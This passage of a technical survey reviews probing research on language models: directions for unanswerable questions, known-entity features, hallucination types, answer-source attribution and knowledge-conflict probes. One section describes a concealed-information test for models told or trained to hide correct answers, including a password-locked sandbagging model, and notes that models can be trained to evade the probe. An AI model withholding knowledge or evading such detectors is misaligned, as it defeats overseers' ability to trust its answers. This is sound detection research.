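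Steering the models by adding the direction made them abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. If the direction represented only what the passage contains, we would not expect adding it to suppress so many answers that were in the passage. The selection step may explain this, since it picked the direction that most strongly promoted the word "unanswerable". The direction may therefore represent a readiness to decline, of which missing evidence is only one cause.

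The probe caught more of the unanswerable questions than the models declined to answer when told they could. It therefore picks up more than the model's decision, and some information about the missing answer is present even when the model goes on to answer.

Lavi and colleagues also applied the directions to SelfAware, a set of questions without passages. Some are unanswerable for reasons such as subjectivity or a lack of scientific consensus. With a reset threshold, F1 was 71.3% to 78.7%. On CREPE, whose questions rest on false premises, it was only 59.1% to 61.9%. The team presents the SelfAware result as a strength, which it is for deciding when to abstain. But it is a drawback for diagnosis, because a user couldn't tell from a high score whether to upload the missing page or stop asking.

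Some of the measured errors came from flaws in the datasets. Of 100 misclassified examples the team examined, 26 had wrong labels and 12 had passages that contained the answer without clearly connecting it to the question. Another 53 errors came from the direction itself.

### Features for known and unknown names

Probing for a missing fact goes back to several lines of work, but much of the current discussion starts from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts without being told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

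$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and the second term penalizes the number of active features. Because only a few features are active at once, a researcher can often work out what each one responds to. Adding $d_j$ to the activations raises the feature, which makes it possible to test its effect.

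Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that, in all four categories, were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

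The best features were in the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-name feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a song that does not exist. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

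The team next changed these features in the chat-tuned version of the model and tested it on 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from writing to that feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. Raising the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, but in one example the model went from declining a question about Wilson Brown, an invented athlete, to making up an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed.

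Certain attention heads normally fetch a person's attributes from the position of the name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, while raising the known-name feature increased it. The features thus seem to affect whether the model looks up a fact, as well as whether it declines to answer.

These features detect whether the model recognizes a name, not whether it knows a particular fact about it. A model could recognize the trade association without knowing that its standard terms allow 45 days. To predict errors on individual questions, Ferrando and colleagues searched for features active just before the reply. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model separated upcoming errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information,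 such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

Later work found that models differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Kazei (2026) recounts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both seem to decline by default unless they recognize the name. On this account, a model confabulates when recognition wrongly switches off the default. Kazei found the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, which answers by default and declines only in response to particular cues. It declined none of 153 questions about obscure older facts and answered 102 of them wrongly. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training cutoff. So a model that doesn't decline may have the fact, or the question may have lacked the cues that make it decline.

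### Errors made with and without the knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested knowledge question by question instead of name by name. They gave three models of seven to nine billion parameters trivia questions without documents. Each model answered every question six times after seeing three solved examples. If none of the six answers was correct, the team labeled the error HK−, a hallucination without the knowledge. If all six were correct, the team asked the question again with a different prompt and labeled any error HK+, a hallucination despite the knowledge.

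The first new prompt asked for truthful answers, the second wrote the request in the voice of a particular persona, and the third described a weak student trying to scrape through a test. The fourth, called snowballing, put three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The first three caused errors on 4% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly six times, and snowballing caused errors on 11% to 24%. With the prompt that asked for truthful answers, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

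In an HK+ error, the model fails to produce a fact that is in its memory. This differs from prior override, in which the model answers from memory despite having a document with the right answer, because no such document was supplied.

Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors, but at most 3.2% of HK− errors. Part of this gap comes from how the HK+ errors were selected. They are questions the model usually gets right but got wrong under one prompt, so it is likely to get them right under another prompt anyway. Still, the result suggests that rewording a question rarely helps when the model doesn't know the answer.

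To test whether the activations also differ, the team trained linear classifiers on activations from the end of each answer to label it HK−, HK+ or correct. Accuracy was 60% to 70% for the snowballing prompts and about 50% for the others, while guessing would give 33%. The activations therefore carry some information about which kind of error the model made. But at 50% accuracy, a system that used such a classifier to choose between fetching a document and rewording the question would often choose wrongly.

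In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues kept the six-answer test and added a second axis, the model's certainty in its wrong answer. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and how much the meaning varied across sampled answers. Crossing the two axes gives four kinds of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
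| The model has the fact (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the fact (HK−) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The models made 9% to 43% of their HK+ errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the team had set the threshold to make this category small and the same questions tended to fall into it when the prompt changed. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors overall but poorly on the high-certainty ones, while classifiers trained on activations did better on them.

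A model's certainty is therefore a poor indicator of whether it knows the answer. A model that confidently answers "30 days" may never have learned the association's term, or may have learned it and failed to recall it. Instruction training seems to make models more certain of their wrong answers. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of its instruction-trained version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

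### Errors that look like recall

If a probe for missing knowledge works by detecting that the model is recalling nothing, it should fail on errors that come from recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Their example is a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, which produces the right answer about where he studied but the wrong one about where he was born. When a model gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it has no such link to recall.

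The team had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, and it got 3,506 right. For each error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because it depended heavily on the subject. They classified 1,406 errors as associated and the other 7,381 as unassociated.

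Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers well and associated errors poorly. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
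| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Unassociated errors made up 94% of completions for the least-viewed subjects and 34% for the most-viewed, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14%. A probe that seems to detect missing knowledge may therefore largely be detecting that the subject is obscure.

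The contrast is partly built in, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject about as much as correct answers do. They acknowledge this for attention and checked other parts of the computation. Disrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. Associated errors make up only 16% of the errors in this dataset, so the low scores in the middle column apply to a minority of errors that are hard to detect. These errors become more common when users ask about famous subjects.

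Refusal training had the same problem. A model trained to decline on unassociated errors declined 82% of new cases of that kind but only 28% of associated ones, and it also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead led the model to decline only 33% of associated cases.

These categories do not match HK+ and HK−. The team did not test whether a model that answers "Chicago" can produce "Honolulu" under another prompt. The activations seem to show whether the model is using something it has learned about the subject. A model can do this even when it makes an HK− error, if what it learned is irrelevant or false.

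### Predicting a refusal and predicting a correct answer

Kazei separates predicting whether a model will decline to answer from predicting whether its answer will be right, both of which a probe might do before the model writes anything. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It covers well-known facts, events after the training cutoff, and obscure facts from before it, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. Without the obscure facts, a probe could predict many errors just by detecting a recent year in the question.

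For the same reason, Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only the question and simple labels such as its subject area. Only a probe's improvement over the best of these classifiers counts as evidence that the activations contribute anything.

The activations improved the prediction of whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For predicting correct answers on Qwen3-1.7B, the activations added 2.4 points over all questions and 3.0 on those from before the cutoff, but on the obscure facts alone the probe did 2.5 points worse than the text classifiers. These last three differences were within the normal variation between test splits.

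This weak result for correctness does not hold for every model. On two established trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, using the activations of Llama 3.2 3B improved the prediction of correct answers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's improvement remained after Kazei removed the questions it had declined to answer. The Llama probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to another dataset without retraining.

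Model size does not explain the difference, since a four-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the smaller one. Kazei suggests that training explains it. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Some of Llama's signal could also come from recognizing the subject, which separated most errors from correct answers in Cheang and colleagues' data.

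Steering showed that the refusal direction controls how a reply begins, while what comes next depends largely on whether the model has the fact. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed its activations toward refusal once, just before the reply. With a push slightly smaller than the activation vector, 97% of the replies opened with refusal wording, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Inserting the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. Pushing away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct.

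Kazei also looked for a feature that marks confabulation among the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found none. The features most active on wrong answers concerned topic and phrasing. The autoencoder reconstructed only about half of the variation in these activations, so it could have missed a confabulation feature. But the result is what we would expect if Qwen3-1.7B confabulates by running its ordinary answering process without the fact it needs.

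### Two pathways to a verdict on the answer

Other probes use activations taken after the model has answered to predict whether the answer is true. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where the information these probes use comes from. They tested 12 models on four datasets, using questions without documents and excluding refusals.

For each finished answer, they blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether this changed the probe's classification of the answer. They called the case question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't. The probe's estimate changed greatly in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Blocking attention from random words in the question had little effect.

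Two further tests supported the division. Replacing the question's key words with those of another question changed the probe's prediction far more often in question-anchored cases. Deleting the question and running only the answer through the model hardly affected the prediction in answer-anchored cases, where it depends on the content of the answer itself.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and were about more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the link from question to answer when they have the knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when they do not. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that correct answers draw heavily on the subject's name. But accuracy and popularity are only proxies for knowledge here, and an answer can depend strongly on the question's subject and still be false, as in associated hallucinations.

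A second probe could predict from unaltered activations which pathway applied, with AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93 on the three models reported in most detail. This shows that the distinction is decodable, which is a narrower claim than the self-awareness Luo and colleagues describe. The pathways are defined by what changes an external probe's verdict, so they describe the evidence available to that probe and may have no role in how the model chose its answer. Even so, adjusting the attention from answer to question according to the predicted pathway improved detection, raising the detector's AUROC on Llama 3 8B from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA.

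### Withheld answers and unknown answers

A model may also give a wrong answer because it has been told or trained to hide the right one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique, the Concealed Information Test, to this problem. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), shows a model several possible answers and compares its activations at the end of each.

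A tester could offer 14, 30, 45 and 60 days as the association's payment period. Before that, the tester needs a set $K$ of other questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question $q$ in the set, PIR takes the activation $x_{q,c(q)}$ at the correct option and subtracts the average activation at the wrong ones. Averaging over questions gives the recognition direction:

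$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\Big(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\Big),$$

where $k_q$ is the number of options. On a new question, the option with the highest projection $r_j = \langle x_{q,j}, w\rangle$ is the one the model appears to recognize. As few as ten known questions were enough to find a working direction.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to contradict what they knew. PIR still picked out the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models did not know, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also worked on models trained to hide their abilities, and reached 93% on one that answered properly only when given a password.

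One of the methods developers use to remove knowledge lowered recognition in Gemma 2 9B from 85% to 39%, about the level for questions whose answers it had never known. Adding the recognition direction at a wrong option made the same model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the direction has some causal influence on the answer.

In practice the tester doesn't know the right answer, so the detector measures how far the model's chosen option $\hat y$ falls below the one it seems to recognize:

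$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat y}.$$

The direction for this score comes from an earlier version of the same model, before it was trained to conceal. The score separated answers the model withheld from answers it didn't know with an AUROC of 0.72 on a model that Dingeto had trained to conceal, and 0.89 and 0.85 on two models built by others. Detectors that used only the models' outputs reached 0.65, 0.85 and 0.86, in the same order, so activations alone were no better than outputs on the last model. Combining activations and outputs gave the best results on both models built by others.

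PIR is useful for diagnosing a knowledge gap because it tests for a specific fact instead of a familiar name or a readiness to decline. However, it needs a list of candidate answers and cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto also showed that a model can be trained to evade it. PIR would probably miss a firm false memory too, because if the model both recognizes and chooses "30 days", the two scores agree and $D$ is zero.

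### What each dataset held fixed

How far any of these signals can be trusted to mean "missing passage" or "missing fact" depends on what else differed between the examples.

| Study | Passage | Knowledge of the fact | What the labels compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues, RepLiQA | With or without the answer | Absent by design | Answerable and unanswerable |
| Lavi and colleagues, other three datasets | With or without the answer | Not measured | Answerable and unanswerable |
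| Ferrando and colleagues | None | Tested through several attributes of each name | Known and unknown names |
| Simhi and colleagues | None | Tested with six answers | HK−, HK+ and correct |
| Cheang and colleagues | None | Not tested apart from the answer itself | Two kinds of error and correct |
| Kazei | None | Judged from date and obscurity | Refused, wrong and correct |
| Luo and colleagues | None | Judged from accuracy and popularity | True and false answers |
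| Dingeto | None | Tested with the options in every rotation | Withheld and unknown |

RepLiQA is the most informative of the missing-passage datasets because the model lacks the fact in both halves and only the passage differs. A probe that detected only gaps in memory could not tell the halves apart, so the direction found in RepLiQA must respond to something about the passage. That direction could still be a general signal that the model cannot answer, since a missing passage in RepLiQA always leaves the model with no source for the answer.

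When the passage lacks the answer but the model remembers it, a signal for missing evidence should stay high, and a signal for being unable to answer should fall. Natural Questions probably contains many such cases. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that, without a passage, models of about the same size answered 31% to 35% of the Natural Questions items correctly six times out of six. But Lavi and colleagues did not measure what their models remembered, so their scores average over questions the models could have answered from memory and questions they could not.

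The missing-fact studies have the opposite gap. Their contexts never contain the evidence, so a feature that tracks a lack of knowledge would look the same as one that tracks a lack of any source. A passage giving Wilson Brown's birthplace would separate the two, because the name would still be unfamiliar but the model could read the answer. Ferrando and colleagues gave their models no such passage, so it remains open whether the unknown-name feature would have stayed active, and whether raising it would still have made the model decline.

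## Probes for the source of an answer and for conflict between sources

When the context and the model's memory could both supply an answer, researchers can probe the activations separately for whether the two sources disagree and for which one produced the answer. Suppose a model learned in training that a payment period is 30 days, and the clause in its context sets 45. The sources conflict whichever figure the model gives. If the model had learned 45 instead, the sources would agree, but it would still matter which one produced the answer, because a model that answers from memory may give 45 again when the next contract sets 60.

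| Memory | Contract | Answer | Conflict | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 45 | Yes | Context |
| 30 | 45 | 30 | Yes | Memory |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | No | Context, memory or both |
| Nothing | 45 | 45 | No | Context |
| 45 | No figure | 45 | No | Memory |
| Nothing | No figure | 30 | No | Neither |

A conflict probe should separate the top two rows from the other four. A source probe should classify the rows by the last column. A probe trained on only some of these rows may learn a signal that fails on the rest.

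*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction in models' outputs. It uses questions that every tested model answers correctly from memory and adds a text that contradicts the answer. It then separately scores which answer the model picks and whether its justification or reasoning mentions the conflict.

### Early probes trained on contradictions

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe for each target, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They first recorded the model's answer to each question without a passage. They then gave the model a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the activations just before the reply. The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about the 8th layer and peaked at about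 90% around the 14th.

The source probe was trained only on the contradicting passages, to predict whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own. It performed best slightly later, at about the 16th or 17th layer. From about the 20th layer, activity was also concentrated in fewer dimensions of the residual stream when the model followed the passage. The same group later used sparse-autoencoder features to steer which answer the model gave.

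Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then chooses a source. The order of the peaks fits this account but doesn't establish it, since the layer where a probe works best may not be where the model uses the information. The conflict probe may also have detected something simpler, such as a passage that names an unlikely person or place. Testing it on false passages about facts the model has never learned would help settle what it detects, because those passages are just as false but contradict nothing in the model's memory.

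*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) probes only for the source of an answer. Each prompt made a false statement and then began the same sentence again, as in "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". Mistral 7B continued with "Microsoft", the answer it also gave without the false statement, so the team labeled the source as memory. They would have labeled it as context if the model had repeated "Toyota". The team chose false answers that the model rated as very unlikely, so a repeated one almost certainly came from the prompt.

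They trained linear probes on some types of relation and tested them on others. The best result was 87% on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, using activations at the end of the relation in the unfinished sentence ("is owned by" in the example). A probe on the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, because the false answer comes later in the prompt.

The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. The models usually repeated the false statement, so balancing the two classes left only about 2,000 prompts. Accuracy depended on which examples the team kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points in some cases. Answers from memory also tended to be about subjects that were more common in a large text collection approximating the training data, so the probe may have partly detected familiar subjects. The first-token test doesn't rule this out, because Ferrando and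 colleagues found signals of familiarity at the end of a name.

### Training without conflict

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that training on contradictions conflates the source of an answer with how the model resolves a conflict. In a contradictory prompt, both sources are available and the label records which one the model used. A probe could learn whatever predicts that choice, such as how strongly the model encodes the fact or how implausible the false statement is. Those cues may be missing or misleading when the contract is the only source of the figure. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't cover sources that agree or are unrelated.

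Brink and colleagues had some reason to expect a signal even when the sources don't conflict. They cite *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* as evidence that information from context and information from memory travel through largely separate attention pathways. To test the idea, they built AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one source should be able to supply each answer.

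They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini choose up to three names from each passage. They then tested in three ways whether the target model could recall each name. One test is a dialogue in which Alice describes something whose name she has forgotten and Bob is about to supply it. Another is a direct question, such as who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. The third gives the passage up to the point where the name first appears. A name counts as known if the model produces it in any test. This standard is deliberately lenient because if a known name were classed as unknown, the model could answer from memory in an example meant to depend on the passage.

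For the "parametric" examples, which used known names, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of the name from the passage so that the tested model had to recall it. For the "contextual" examples, which used unknown names, the name stayed in the passage and GPT-4o mini removed a different name, so that both classes contained edited text. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence of the form "The [description] is called", which the tested model completed. This produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

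The main probe combines all the layers instead of choosing one. It learns a number $\theta_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, turns these numbers into weights and averages the activations $h_\ell$:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{\theta_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}, \qquad \bar h = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b).$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. The function $\sigma$ converts the final score into $p$, the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. Training fits $\theta$, $w$ and $b$ together. At the first token of the answer, the weights peaked at layer 16 for Llama, 19 for Mistral and 21 for Qwen.

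The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, on articles that the probes had not seen in training.

| Model | Last layer, first token of answer | All layers, first token of answer | All layers, end of name | Nonlinear probe, end of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

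Some of this performance could come from the wording of the passages. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, partly because passages about known names used broader terms such as "countries". Scores were higher at the end of the name, but there a probe could separate the classes by detecting repetition. By that point the model has written the whole name, and in the contextual examples the name also appears in the passage.

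Brink and colleagues then tested the linear probe at the first token of the answer on other datasets without retraining it. On SQuAD questions that the models could not answer without the paragraph, it labeled 92% to nearly 100% of answers as contextual. On WebQuestions, a set of trivia questions without passages, it labeled 96% to nearly 100% as parametric. It also outperformed the earlier probe on contradictory prompts of the kind Tighidet and colleagues used.

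| Model | Trained on contradictions | Trained on AttriWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.640 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.757 | 0.793 |

The AttriWiki probe was much weaker on facts about companies and products, which its training data barely covers. On these facts, it scored 0.369 for Mistral and 0.633 for Qwen, below the 0.762 of the probe trained on contradictions.

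Brink and colleagues suggest that training a probe on examples without conflicts is preferable. Their comparison can't show this by itself, because the AttriWiki probe also combines all layers and uses activations from the first token of the answer instead of the end of the prompt. Testing the claim would require training the same kind of probe on both datasets. But the scores show that a probe can do fairly well on conflicts even when its training data contains none.

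### Using the evidence or merely having it

AttriWiki removes the conflict, but its two classes differ in two ways. The model knows the fact only in the parametric examples, and the passage contains it only in the contextual examples.

| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | Not in the training data | "Contextual" |
| Passage lacks the answer | "Parametric" | Not in the training data |

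A probe could separate these classes by detecting which source the model used, whether the passage contains the answer, or whether the model knows the fact. Brink and colleagues ran three checks that help narrow down which of these the probe detects.

When questions the model could already answer were paired with random, unrelated paragraphs, the probe labeled 92% of the answers parametric. So it doesn't label an answer contextual just because the prompt includes a passage. However, a probe that only detects whether the passage contains the answer would also label these answers parametric.

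When both memory and the paragraph could supply the answer, the probe labeled 87.1% of the answers contextual, so it does not only detect whether a model knows the fact. Brink and colleagues infer that the models tend to use the paragraph when both sources are available. They may be right, but they did not independently measure which source the models used, and a probe that only detected whether the paragraph contained the answer would give the same result. Comparing the probe's labels with the results of an input-swapping test would help settle this.

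In the hardest check, the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated paragraph. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the nonlinear probe's to 0.541, which the team describes as close to random. The answer's presence in the text was apparently enough to change many of the probes' labels. But the team did not verify that the paragraphs were unrelated in meaning. The text may also have helped the model produce the answer, in which case a contextual label would be partly right.

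The contradictory prompts are more informative than these checks. Each one contains a candidate answer, and the model has its own answer to each question, so neither the presence of an answer nor knowledge of the fact can separate the classes. The scores of 0.77 to 0.81 must reflect something else, most likely the source the model used. Repetition could also explain them, because only answers from the context repeat a word in the prompt. The result with misplaced answers suggests that repetition accounts for some of the signal but probably not all of it.

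The probe's labels also helped somewhat to predict errors. When the model knew the fact and the paragraph was unrelated, errors increased by up to about 70% if the label was contextual. When the model needed the paragraph, errors increased by about 30% if the label was parametric. Many errors remained even when the label matched the right source. For example, a model could take the wrong number from the right contract.

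In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) encountered the same ambiguity when they asked models where their answers came from. They asked simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and paired each with a one-sentence document. After the model answered, they asked it whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

After the model answered, but before it was asked about the answer's source, the team edited the vectors it had stored for later tokens to read. Replacing the document's vectors never changed the reported source in any of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, although the models could quote the new document. The team then replaced the vectors for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. The reports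 therefore depended on information left over from producing the answer, and rereading the document cannot explain them. The team used only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so the results don't show how often such reports are accurate.

This leftover information could reflect which source the model used or only which sources it had. If the document gives Paris as the capital of France and the model reports the document as its source, it may still have recalled Paris from memory. Afendulev and colleagues had computed a direction from the difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, which doesn't separate the two possibilities. They then computed a second direction using the same document throughout, one that named Tokyo as the capital, and changed only whether the instructions told the model to follow the document or to prefer its own knowledge. They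 subtracted the effect that the same change in instructions had when the document was irrelevant.

The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.57, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This overlap suggests that the original direction includes some information about use. The new direction is also an imperfect measure of use, because the answers differed too, between Tokyo and Paris. Afendulev and colleagues leave the question open.

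### Answers that neither source supports

A two-way probe gives memory a probability of $p$ and the context $1-p$. If the contract lacks a payment period and the model invents 30 days, the probe still has to split the probability between memory and context. A value near 0.5 would be ambiguous, because it could equally mean that both sources contributed. Training also does not push the probe toward 0.5 in cases it has never seen.

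On WebQuestions, the probe labeled nearly all the replies parametric. Brink and colleagues count these answers as parametric because there was no passage for them to come from. But models of this size presumably don't know all the answers, so they must have confabulated some replies, and the probe must have labeled most of those parametric too. A "parametric" label therefore seems to mean that the answer did not come from a passage, whether or not the model recalled it.

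Adding a third class for "neither" would require better labels than the earlier source probe had. Tighidet and colleagues discarded answers that matched neither the false statement in the prompt nor the model's original answer. For example, Llama 3 8B originally answered Oregon when asked about the capital of Harney County. After a prompt that placed the capital in Taiwan, it answered Burns, the actual county seat. They therefore counted Burns as having no defined source, although it almost certainly came from memory.

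Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that a single direction running from context to memory can't represent every way the two combine. They measure the activation $h$ along two perpendicular directions, $u_c$ for context and $u_m$ for memory:

$$c = |\langle u_c, h\rangle|, \qquad m = |\langle u_m, h\rangle|.$$

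Both scores can be high when the sources support each other, and in principle both can be low when neither contributes. To follow the balance through a longer text, Islam and colleagues convert the scores into shares, $c/(c+m)$ and $m/(c+m)$. The shares always add up to one, so they can't show when both contributions are small.

The original scores are more useful for this purpose. On a set of document-based tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's context score averaged 1.86 for hallucinated responses and 1.94 for other responses, while its memory score averaged 2.23 and 2.09. Only the context score was lower when the model hallucinated. This does not directly test confabulation, because some of the hallucinations may have been facts the model recalled and added to what the documents said. The directions may also partly represent instructions, because the team learned them from prompts that told the model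 to follow the context, its memory or both.

### Conflict probes in new domains

If models have a general signal for conflict, a probe trained on one subject should work on another. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters, training probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic champions and applying them to Python programming. In the programming conflicts, the prompt stated that a function or operator the model would normally use was no longer available, and sometimes gave a replacement.

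Probes trained and tested on the same domain reached 97% to 100% accuracy in the later layers. When they were tested on a different domain, accuracy was close to 50%, or chance, in most layers. The clearest exception was the largest model, where cross-domain accuracy rose above chance in layers 18 to 21 and peaked at 80.65% in layer 20. In the three-billion-parameter model, it fell to 28.41% in layer 23. A score that far below chance means the probe still separated the two classes but with the labels reversed. It had probably learned a feature that occurred with conflict in the trivia questions but without conflict in the programming tasks.

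Bae and colleagues conclude that these models mostly represent conflict in ways specific to each domain, with signs of a more general representation as they get larger. One model out of three is weak evidence for a trend with size. The failures may also be partly due to the probe's threshold. In many layers the accuracy was exactly 50.00% with no variation between runs, which is what a probe would score on a balanced test if it put every example in the same class. A direction can rank the examples correctly and still produce this score if the threshold is wrong for the new domain. Lavi and colleagues had to reset the threshold of their direction for unanswerable questions when they changed datasets. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would show whether the same problem occurred here.

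It is also unclear whether these probes detected the source of an answer or a conflict between sources. Bae and colleagues describe them as identifying the source the model relied on, but the data they list are conflicting and true statements, with 234 of each for programming. The largest model gave the false capital in fewer than 3% of cases, so source labels for that set would have been extremely unbalanced. The probes more likely detected conflict, in which case the 80.65% result is not evidence that a source probe transfers from trivia to code.

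*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports better transfer. Its conflict probe was trained on pairs of short statements, one consistent with the model's memory and one edited to contradict it, and it generalized well to statements taken from retrieved documents. This is an easier change than moving from trivia to programming, since the probe receives a short factual sentence in both cases. Larger Qwen models separated the two kinds of statement more clearly. The highest divergence between activations for the two kinds, in any layer measured, was 0.34 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.66 for the 8-billion one and 0.70 for the 32-billion one. Adding irrelevant text made the separation less clear.

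Conflict in the input doesn't always affect what the model does. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a conflict that exists between the sources from one that becomes active during the model's reasoning. When they gave vision-language models contradictory inputs, the contradiction appeared in the written reasoning in 78% to 90% of cases. If a model never finds the payment clause, its memory of 30 days contradicts the contract's 45, but the conflict would stay inactive. A probe for active conflict would correctly find none and miss the error.

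## Probes of vision-language models for missing or conflicting visual evidence

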